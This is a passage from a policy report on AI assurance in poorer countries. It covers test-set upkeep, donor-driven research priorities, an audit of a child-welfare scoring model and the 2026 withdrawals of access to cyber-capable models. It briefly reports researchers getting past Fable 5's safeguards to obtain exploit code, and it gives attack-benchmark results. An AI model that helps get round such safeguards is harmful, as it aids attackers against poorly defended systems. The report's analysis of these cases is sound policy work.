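After a single test, a government still has to decide which systems to test next and what to do about a bad result. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America and set out five steps for building a national system of "assurance", which means assessing whether AI deserves trust and telling people the result.

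A government should first decide what to assure by assessing the country's AI risks and listing the qualities that systems ought to have. People disagree about which risks to include, and a foreign test set can easily leave out an important one. BBQ, a widely used American test for bias, covers race, age and religion but not caste, so testers in India had to change it or write their own.

Next, the government decides how to assure each quality. This can take a lot of work. To adapt BBQ for India, evaluators checked every question template, machine-translated the questions into seven languages, had people verify the translations and developed new measures before running any experiments. Where such tests are too difficult, Dias suggests checking how an organisation manages AI instead. That costs less, but an organisation could pass such a check and still have a chatbot that gives unsafe advice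 in Telugu.

The third step is to build capacity, which takes training, computing power, reliable internet, local data and money. India's initial budget for this kind of work was about $2 million and Brazil's about $7 million, compared with $65 million for the British institute in 2025. These figures may not cover the same activities, but the gap is so large that India and Brazil can hire far fewer people.

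A country also has to set the criteria a system must meet, through laws, official guidance or technical standards. A tool can calculate that 4 per cent of a chatbot's replies were dangerous, but only someone with authority can set the limit for clinics, which might be 1 per cent. Other laws can make testing more expensive. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use complicated and costly methods to test AI safety because data protection laws restricted where personal data could go. Dias argues that removing people's identities from the data could have protected them equally well for a fraction of the cost.

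The last step is international cooperation, such as the joint tests, shared tools, cloud access and loans of expert staff. Regional groups may be more useful for language work, since neighbouring countries often share a language and could split the cost of translating a test set.

A poor country does not have to complete these steps in order. A national risk assessment may take a year, and a $20,000 test of one clinic chatbot could provide some of the assessment's best evidence. The test would also train local people to write prompts and score replies. Tattle, a civil society group in India, worked on a similarly small scale when it brought together social workers, journalists and other Hindi speakers to write more than 1,000 prompts about hate speech and sex crimes.

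### Keeping tools and tests up to date

Free software needs regular repairs, for instance when a company changes its model's interface or someone finds a security flaw in a program the tool relies on. The British and Singaporean developers make many of these repairs for all users, and this may be more useful to a regulator than the original download. They do this at their own governments' expense and have no obligation to users abroad. If either government stopped paying for the work, users could keep their copy of the tool but would need a programmer to maintain it.

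Several countries could share that programmer. If ten regulators split a salary of $45,000 a year, the figure assumed for technical staff in Cape Town, each would pay $4,500 a year. The programmer could also contribute fixes and code for connecting local models to the original project, which would give recipients some say in its development. But the job would have to be permanent, and short grants rarely allow that. All 12 projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on time-limited money or credits, and none documented all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but no dedicated computing on the public record.

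Test sets go out of date even if the software keeps working. When models score almost perfectly on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that two of the three test sets in its 2024 pilot were "likely saturated". This did not matter much for a rehearsal, but a regulator that used those two to choose between models would learn very little. Medical guidelines and laws also change, so a reply that doctors once marked correct may later be wrong.

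Models can memorise test prompts that have been published. The multilingual test set is in Moonshot's public repository, where any institution can use it for free and any developer can collect it as training data. Keeping the whole set secret would prevent developers from training on it, but then no other country could use the translations.

A regulator could compromise by publishing 400 of its 500 prompts and keeping 100 private. If a model did much better on the public prompts, its developer might have trained it on them. A gap of a few points could be due to chance, because a score of 80 per cent on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Translating and checking 100 replacement prompts a year would cost $1,200 at the prices above, not counting the time to write them.

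Retesting one updated model would cost about $2,700 more. A regulator that did this four times a year would spend about $11,000, more than half the price of the original test. It could save money by running a smaller version of the test after minor updates. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, has a reduced version designed to cost less to run. A smaller test can miss rare failures, so the regulator would still need the full one whenever a supplier replaced the model.

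## Who decides which risks count

Even when a testing tool is free, someone has to decide what to test. A donor worried about biological weapons may pay a laboratory to find out whether a model can help someone make one, while the local government would rather know whether its welfare software rejects people who qualify. Most under-resourced institutions can afford only a few tests a year, so whoever picks the topics also decides which harms will probably go unnoticed.

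### Model risk and deployment risk

In July 2026 Orembo argued that international safety work increasingly measures model risk and overlooks deployment risk. Model risk is harm from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping to plan a cyberattack, while deployment risk is harm from how and where an institution uses a system. A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still do harm when a bank or ministry in another country starts to use it.

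Credit scoring is one of Orembo's examples. Suppose a lender's system relies on payslips, tax records and bank statements. A market trader who earns a steady living in cash has none of these, so the system gives the trader a low score. The software is working as its makers intended, and a more capable model would probably do no better, because it would lack the same records. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the loans offered to informal and salaried workers. The trader would also need a way to appeal.

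Orembo adds that safety rules often assume working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press. Where these exist, a journalist may write about a worrying test result or a customer may sue. Disclosing the same result may change nothing in a country where no regulator has the power to act on it.

The two kinds of risk often overlap. In a phone scam that imitates a relative's voice, the damage depends on how well the model copies voices and how easily the victim can send money to a stranger through a mobile money service. Official testing is somewhat broader than Orembo's account suggests, since the joint tests of 2025 covered fraud and leaks of private data. But those tests examined models and simulated agents, not a real lender's decisions, so they would not have found the trader's problem.

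Few developing countries had a say in what those tests covered. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes how the Seoul summit of 2024 added "inclusivity" to the safety agenda. Ten countries and the European Union agreed there to form a network of safety institutes, but most of those countries were rich. Orembo, also of Research ICT Africa, quotes Costa Rica's science minister as saying that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks.

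### A system that scored 3.9 million children

Independent audits of systems already in use are rare in developing countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children who needed support, but the audit was never published. The model combined 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Every month it produced lists for childhood offices in pilot areas, with suggested alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores.

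The model estimated how likely a child was to enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but officials presented its score as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers chose this target because the model could predict it better than the alternatives. Many children whose rights are severely violated never enter such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore pointed caseworkers towards children who resembled the agency's past cases.

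The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which means it would rank a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not 94 per cent of the time. A caseworker could easily mistake this for 94 per cent accuracy. At the alert threshold, the model missed 27 per cent of the children who were separated. The table applies the audit's figures to 100,000 children, about 300 of whom would be separated.

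| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| **Total** | **300** | **99,700** | **100,000** |

Only about one child in 23 with an alert would later be separated. The alerts are still of some use, because the model finds 219 of the 300 children who would be separated, while choosing 5,000 children at random would find about 15. But a caseworker who trusted the 0.94 might neglect children without an alert, including the 81 the model missed. Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead.

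The model also gave high-risk predictions to children who were citizens at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children, perhaps because many migrants lack a national identity number and barely appear in the records. The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, yet indigenous children still got higher scores. Scores were also higher for children with less educated parents and in areas with lower incomes, and Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had excluded them from its training and testing.

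Eticas had broad access to the data because the international institution that funded the system wanted an audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Confidentiality terms still prevent Eticas from naming the country or the funder, and it does not know whether anyone acted on its advice. Because the report is unpublished, parents cannot challenge a flaw they don't know about, and outsiders must rely on the auditors' own summary.

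Other investigators had trouble getting access to the systems they wanted to examine. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana for this reason. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups had to sue before a court ordered access to the city's facial recognition system. Technical experts then found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted the system to people on that list. The court declared the system unconstitutional. None of these systems was a frontier model, so even perfect testing of frontier models would not have covered them.

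Development banks, aid agencies and a UN body paid for most of the work in *Open Veins*, one project at a time. That work produced one fully published audit, of a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's high-risk predictions were right 68 per cent of the time for men and 39 per cent for women. Eticas also carried out 13 shorter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German aid agency GIZ, and the two published a free guide to the method.

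Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the shortage of audits ultimately comes from a shortage of funding, because capacity grows once somebody pays for the work. This is only partly convincing. They explain that their own audits are cheap because Eticas has already done several hundred audits and assessments. A new team in Kampala would first have to pay to gain that experience.

### The African agenda and the Global South network

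Researchers in Africa set out a wider programme in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. The data end in November 2023, so the number has probably risen.

The agenda has five parts. Governments would base AI policy on human rights and focus mainly on the people most likely to be harmed. A new African AI safety institute would test models and study risks. Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach the public about AI. A warning system would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation, supported by test sets in at least 25 African languages. The African Union would hold a yearly safety forum, which would also bargain with technology companies on behalf of its members. This might get better terms for countries too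 small to interest a large AI company.

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that works mainly on Africa, led the paper. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), Canada's IDRC and Britain's FCDO fund its largest projects, and it has also worked with Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation. One of the paper's 25 authors works at IDRC.

The same two donors fund the African safety hub in Cape Town. A major part of the hub's current work is a register of AI harms to women and girls, which it is compiling with community organisations. The proposed continental institute still did not exist by July 2026, when Orembo called for one under the African Union.

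A second group, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, brings together 15 organisations, mostly from Africa, India and Latin America. ("Global South" is a loose term for developing countries.) Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the network's launch at the India summit in February.

The network announced five projects: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, advice on public purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help doctors. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the launch of why this work needs native speakers. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency.

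The network does not appear to have announced who funds it. Its members include a laboratory of the technology company Cognizant, and a Microsoft executive spoke at the launch. So far it has mainly made plans and sent recommendations to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced that the network would write a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is a founding member, warned that several such networks were starting at once and should avoid competing.

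Foreign donors pay for much of this research, but most of its topics are local, which is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that rich donors push African researchers into work on frontier risks. Donors may still influence the research in subtler ways. Canada adopted an explicitly feminist aid policy in 2017, and a hub it helps to fund now does much of its work on harms to women and girls. These harms are real and local groups help to describe them, so it is unclear from the topic alone who chose it.

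### Why poor countries have a stake in frontier risks

An attacker can use a model made in California or Hangzhou against a hospital anywhere, and poor countries have few people who can repel such an attack. Where many people keep their savings on their phones, an attack on one mobile money company could stop wage payments and food purchases across a country.

Segun and colleagues describe fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. They also report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. That figure is a poor measure of damage, because automated systems can count every suspicious connection as a threat.

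During Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, false rumours led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. A country with few hospital beds, late vaccines and widespread AI-generated rumours would struggle badly against an engineered disease. Nobody seems to have measured how the harm from an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack would be divided between rich and poor countries, but these weaknesses make it plausible that the poorest would suffer most.

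Catastrophic harm would also be harder to undo. A lender can correct its scoring system next year and offer loans to the people it rejected, although some of them will have lost a business by then. By contrast, nobody can recall a virus once it has been released. This is a good reason to spend money guarding against a catastrophe that may never happen, even while ordinary systems do damage every day.

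Several researchers from or working on developing countries make this case themselves. Segun and colleagues want the African institute to have enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Orembo calls concerns about these models legitimate. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation, argues that people in developing countries should help write the rules because the risks cross borders. According to Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), a session at the India summit examined how developing countries could act together on frontier safety.

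In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) suggest that regional bodies pool scientists and speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks. Researchers in each country would study local problems, such as AI's effects on informal work and the safety of models in local languages, instead of duplicating the work of foreign institutes.

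This division makes sense because a small institute cannot reduce every large risk. A Kenyan team would usually learn little by repeating a British test of how much a model helps with pathogens, but it could add much by checking whether the model's safeguards hold in Kiswahili. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English but helps in another language endangers everyone, so some local work also reduces frontier risk.

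### How funding changes what people study

Donors usually state what they want in a call for proposals, and researchers with other interests can adjust their plans or not apply. Nvidia's British gift, for instance, pays only for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI for the Global Majority* describes a call for applied research that Microsoft funds and helps to run. Applicants may still criticise the company, but a funder that helps run a programme can influence which questions researchers study.

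Foreign institutions often lead projects about a region. iAfrica reports that a German foundation is funding a €1.87 million project, led by the University of Bremen, to bring African priorities into AI governance. The project has Nigerian and South African partners and runs for four years, which is long enough to employ people properly. But if Bremen holds the budget, the partners will need its agreement to change the project's direction.

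Borrowed tests also influence which risks researchers study, though less visibly. A laboratory can run a well-known English test set in an afternoon and compare its results with everyone else's. Writing a new test about welfare claims in Luganda takes months, and there are no earlier results to compare against. A young researcher who needs publications to get a job has good reason to choose the English test. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* considers publication incentives as one possible cause of a similar mismatch between needs and research in medicine, along with industry and the concentration of research in rich countries.

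New funding can reduce the amount of local work. A hub might have six people who can run evaluations when a donor pays for two posts in biological weapons testing. If the hub couldn't find anyone else with the right skills, it would move two of its staff into those posts, and its local testing would lose a third of its people. If the donor also paid to train two graduates, the hub would lose only some of its trainers' time.

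There seem to be no good figures on how often this happens. The Cape Town fellowship on Manifund had funding for six places in cooperative AI (the study of how AI systems work with one another and with people). It might have drawn its fellows away from local projects, or it might equally have trained people who would otherwise have left the field.

Donors pay for some research on deployment. IDRC, the FCDO, Community Jameel and Google.org are spending more than 5 million Canadian dollars (about US$3.6 million) to find out which AI tools help people in poorer countries and who benefits. The scheme grew out of the AI4D Funders Collaborative, whose donors have committed over $100 million. On those figures, it accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the total, although other grants may also include some evaluation.

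### Evidence from health research

Medicine offers better evidence on donors' influence, because researchers can compare the money spent on a disease with the harm it does. They usually measure that harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. *One step forward, one step sideways?* cites a calculation by Shiffman covering 42 major donors and 20 infectious diseases from 1996 to 2003. The donors spent almost $2,500 a year per DALY on polio and $0.58 on acute respiratory infections.

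Part of this 4,000-fold gap is justified, because polio caused few DALYs by then only because vaccination had nearly wiped it out, and donors were paying to finish the job. A similar comparison for AI would be misleading in the same way. AI-assisted pandemics have caused no DALYs so far, but that doesn't make work to prevent them a waste. Figures on past harm are much more useful for choosing between harms that are already happening, such as unfair lending and faulty medical advice.

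*Health research in the Western Cape province, South Africa* found that about 65 per cent of the province's health research funding went to HIV, tuberculosis or both. Injury research received very little, although the province has a very high burden of injuries. Most of the injury research received money from the South African government or smaller funders.

The pattern in Uganda was milder. According to *An assessment of Makerere University College of Health Sciences*, the college had twice as many grants for HIV as for malaria, although malaria killed 116,800 people in Uganda in 2009 and HIV killed 64,000. Its research still broadly matched the national health plan. HIV was a terrible problem in both countries, so the complaint is that donors gave it disproportionate attention, not that they invented a need.

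Researchers can also turn down funded projects that do not suit their country, and *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries* reports that some in Zambia did. In its interviews there, 24 respondents felt strongly that donors' priorities displaced domestic ones. But respondents saw a mismatch whatever the source of the money, partly because Zambia had not clearly settled its own priorities. This problem is common. In *Health Research Profile*, only 3 of 12 countries reported having national priorities for health research.

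These findings make it likely that donors also influence AI research, but they don't show how much. They come from fairly old health research, and AI has no equivalent of the DALY for comparing a rejected loan with a stolen identity. Donors may also bias AI research in a different direction, since those behind the African agenda have favoured social harms. The lesson about missing national priorities probably applies best to AI, because a country that has not decided what it needs is in a weak position to turn down an unsuitable offer.

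### What donors and recipients could change

Donors could put recipients on the panels that choose projects, which would help with close decisions, such as whether a test in Hausa is more urgent than one in Yoruba. But a panel can choose only among the proposals it receives, and a call for work on AI agents will not attract a study of credit scoring, so recipients would also have to help write the call. In a small field, recipients will know many of the applicants, so a panel for East Africa might need members from West Africa or India to avoid conflicts of interest. Local panelists may also know little about the people affected. A professor in Nairobi, for example, may know little more about market traders than an official in Ottawa does.

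Core funding goes further because it pays for an institution's general work and lets the institution choose its projects. Project grants are more usual. IDRC's *CIAIRN*, for example, provides 2.35 million Canadian dollars over 24 months for a network on inclusive AI. If an institute received the same sum as core funding, it could test a welfare system as soon as complaints came in, without waiting for a suitable funding call. The Western Cape results give this some support, since domestic money paid for much of the research that large donors neglected. The Zambian interviews suggest that core funding won't be enough if nobody has agreed on priorities. It also doesn't change publication incentives, so the institute would have to reward staff for useful local reports as well as journal articles.

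Choosing test topics locally requires a list of candidates. *Setting research priorities across science, technology, and health sectors*, a study of Tanzania, recommends a national research agenda to direct outside money towards a country's own needs. For AI, the agenda could start with a public register of the systems that government bodies use. GobLab, a university group in Chile, maintains such a register and has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021. A regulator could rank the systems by how many people they affect, how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can appeal, and the child-welfare model would come near the top of most such rankings.

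A government may not want to test its own most troubling systems, though. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credit facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists fear the state will use the cameras against its critics. The police are unlikely to volunteer for an audit. In the child-welfare case, a foreign funder prompted the inspection, so outside funders can sometimes expose what a government would prefer to ignore. A donor could let civil society groups choose one test in every three, and refuse to pay for any test without an agreed publication date.

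A regional institute with ten evaluators could assign two of them to frontier risks. They would read foreign evaluations, question the methods and repeat the parts that depend on local languages. The other eight could test the systems that lenders, clinics and ministries in the region already use. If a new model made attacks on mobile money much easier, the institute could move more evaluators to frontier risks for a few months, provided its grants allowed it.

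## Access to restricted models and its withdrawal

A regional institute that assigns two evaluators to frontier risks will soon need restricted models, which only approved users can access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. By early June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A bank or power company can use such a model to fix flaws in its systems before attackers exploit them, while a testing institute needs it to learn what attackers could do with a similar model.

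Access to a restricted model is a transfer even if the user pays for every query, because the permission itself is not for sale. The developer decides who gets it and can take it back. A recipient in Cape Town keeps its donated servers if the donor loses interest, but a recipient that loses model access keeps only the work it has already done.

### Who was offered access

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members for its scheme, Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The company chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

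Anthropic did not name the countries (Business Today, 2026). The Financial Times named 14, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Thirteen are high-income countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan, and the other is India. The list is incomplete, but it includes no low-income country.

Very few governments had their own access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported in early June that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had access and that Anthropic had offered it to the European Union after talks.

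OpenAI had moved faster in Europe. In May it offered the European Commission access to its model GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the company had also begun to contact member states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Quartz (2026) reported that the offer extended to businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office. The Commission wanted access so that it could follow the model's deployment closely.

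OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the terms. If someone asks for a program that exploits a known flaw, the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless alternative, such as a scanner. A verified defender gets the program and can use it to check a repair, but the model will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the program against a live system for authorised tests. Its users must pass stricter identity checks, secure their accounts against phishing, and accept monitoring and limits on its use.

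OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, since it had trained the model mainly to refuse less. The EU was therefore mainly getting permission to do more with similar capabilities. OpenAI's announcement did not exclude any country from the middle level, so a security team in a low-income state could apply. But neither company is known to have approached a low-income government.

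Some poor countries could not officially use even the public products. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that until September 2026, people who opened Claude in the Democratic Republic of the Congo saw a page saying it was unavailable there. Many got round the block with software that hid their location. The digital ministry then announced, after official contact with Anthropic, that Claude was available. Neither side explained what had changed. Before then, a Congolese regulator could not have opened an ordinary account to test Claude, whatever its budget.

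Choosing partners by how many people they reach makes sense up to a point. When a web browser's maker fixes a flaw, a clinic in Kinshasa gets the fix too, if someone there installs the update. But software written for one small country may not be maintained by any partner with that reach. An attack on every computer in Barbados would directly affect fewer than 300,000 people, so the island's tax system would rank very low on a list ordered by reach.

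Access also creates work. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that its model finds. If a ministry received a list of 400 suspected flaws and each took a programmer one day, two programmers would need about ten months to get through them. Until they finished, anyone who stole the list could use it to find unrepaired weaknesses in the ministry's systems.

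### The export order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was on general sale, while only a few Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Three days later, a US government export control order required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

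Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the Commerce Department now required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models to any foreign person. This covered a Kenyan in New York, though an American in Nairobi could in principle have kept using Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. On the legal site Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

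The letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had not published it when Tech Policy Press examined the case. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers judged the safeguards extremely strong. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

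On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Punto Informatico's *Gli USA limitano Mythos 5 e GPT-5.6, la Cina riduce il gap*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Fable had been on sale for three days and then unavailable for nearly 19. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos, because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government when the controls ended.

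Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to give Fable "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

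Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside official evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Under-resourced governments lack these things, but Anthropic promised them to one of the richest governments in the world, which also had the power to shut its products down.

Fable returned with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A regulator that had tested Fable on 10 June would have had to repeat at least part of the test in July.

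The practical damage was probably small, because few institutions could have come to depend on a model in three days. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* accepts this, but stresses that African governments learned of the order from the news and had nowhere to appeal. Siglia, a South African start-up with 275 software agents, did suffer. TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI* reports that its co-founder, Dewald van Staden, spent the Friday setting up new agents on Fable and found on Sunday that the whole team of agents had stopped. Anthropic's older models were still running, so software that switched to one of them automatically might have kept the agents going.

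Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing, but told it after the order that access was no longer possible. Members such as the industrial security company Dragos kept using Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The difference may be that Dragos is American and ENISA is not, but Anthropic did not give its reasons.

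### The British institute's interrupted access

The UK AI Security Institute was created in 2023 and soon began testing leading models before their release. The companies allow this voluntarily. For example, the institute helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the British institute its new Mythos 5.1, which it released only to some American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

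The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared new models with partners. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Unlike the June order, this was only a request, but Anthropic appears to have complied. The institute's access had always depended on goodwill, so it had no contract or law to rely on.

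Even a short delay in access can matter. The developer can fix a weakness the institute finds before release, before anyone gets hurt. If the institute receives the model three weeks after launch, criminals may have spent that time looking for the same weakness.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would continue to test models before release. He was "very confident" of this, but warned that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

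Britain got this result with advantages that few recipients have. Its institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Narayan reportedly lobbied for the change himself, and he credited a summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. A low-income government in the same position would have less to offer and fewer people to make its case, so it would probably wait longer and might never regain access.

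This case cannot show how much longer, because no low-income state is known to have had early access that the White House could interrupt. A government that used only public models lost nothing in September. When Fable returned on 1 July, South African customers got it back the same day as British ones, without their government having to negotiate. A recipient's standing in Washington seems to matter most for special access, such as Mythos or testing before release, and much less for products on general sale.

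### Open-weight models as a fallback

No foreign government can switch off a model that runs on the recipient's own machines. Brookings notes that researchers have proposed open access to models as a practical way for poorer countries to take part in AI safety. Open access also lets evaluators repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a closed model at any time. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says customers in Europe and Asia looked for less erratic suppliers after the June order, and it points to China's open-weight models as one alternative.

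The United States set a precedent in the 1990s when it treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. According to the Atlantic Council, American companies sold weakened security products abroad or left foreign markets. The controls collapsed partly because free encryption software spread around the world. European governments pushed for the change and got it first, while African states benefited later without having shaped it.

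Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out two differences between AI and encryption. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, so customers have no copy to pass on. A frontier model also usually needs a data centre to run, while encryption runs on an ordinary computer.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best evidence of how far such models trail. The table uses results reported by Woodward and Rogoyski. The first row shows how often a model could run arbitrary code on the target, across 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of a browser that runs web programs.

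| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control gained through a V8 flaw | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the table suggests. American companies have also released stronger models since July, and the gap may have widened or narrowed.

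These tests measured attacks, but the gap may be smaller for finding and repairing flaws, which is mainly what a defender needs to do. Punto Informatico reports that researchers found GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much defensive work, such as reviewing code, sorting security logs and deciding which repairs to make first, doesn't need a frontier model.

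An open-weight model cannot replace a closed one when an institute wants to test the closed model itself. British evaluators who could not use Mythos 5.1 would have learned nothing about its safeguards by testing Kimi K3.

The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than four times what a server with eight H100s has. Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs or similar chips. The cluster imagined earlier for Cape Town had 64 GPUs in total, and its servers cost $3.6 million. An institute could rent 64 GPUs at $5 an hour each and test the model for ten hours for $3,200. Running a national service on them all year would cost $2.8 million.

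Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build its own system for running models across government and critical services. Few low-income states could afford such a system alone, but neighbours could share one. A smaller model on a single server may be enough for a clinic chatbot, if doctors have tested it. A government that starts looking for GPUs only after losing access may struggle to find any, because American AI companies are buying so much of the supply.

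Open-weight models can also become harder to obtain. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store a lawful copy in advance, because a download site can close as easily as a company's service.

The main objection to open-weight models is that criminals can download them too. Anyone who has the parameters can train away the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Countries with few defenders would be among the easiest targets. These risks are a strong argument against releasing the most dangerous models, but a much weaker one against a government keeping a copy of a model that is already public, because attackers have it anyway.

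In July a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were in Washington that week arguing the opposite about Chinese open-weight models. Each side's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

Restricting a model may not delay attackers for long. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, a state without access to Mythos has to prepare for attacks that use similar models before it can use one in its own defence.

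### Contract terms against a withdrawal

Mottley's shut-off condition would let a buyer end a service, but recipients also need terms for when the supplier or its government ends it. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review the clauses on export controls, suspension, termination and force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control. Depending on the wording, a government order could count as such an event, leaving the customer with no claim.

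The table shows how far different protections would work in each case.

| Protection | If the company decides to stop | If its government orders it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | Gives the recipient time to move | Fails if the order takes effect at once |
| Right to keep and publish results | Protects finished work | Protects finished work if the recipient holds its own copies |
| Automatic switch to the supplier's next-best model | Keeps the service running | Works if the order covers only some models, as in June |
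| Refund or extension of unused credits | Covers part of the loss | Depends on the force majeure clause |
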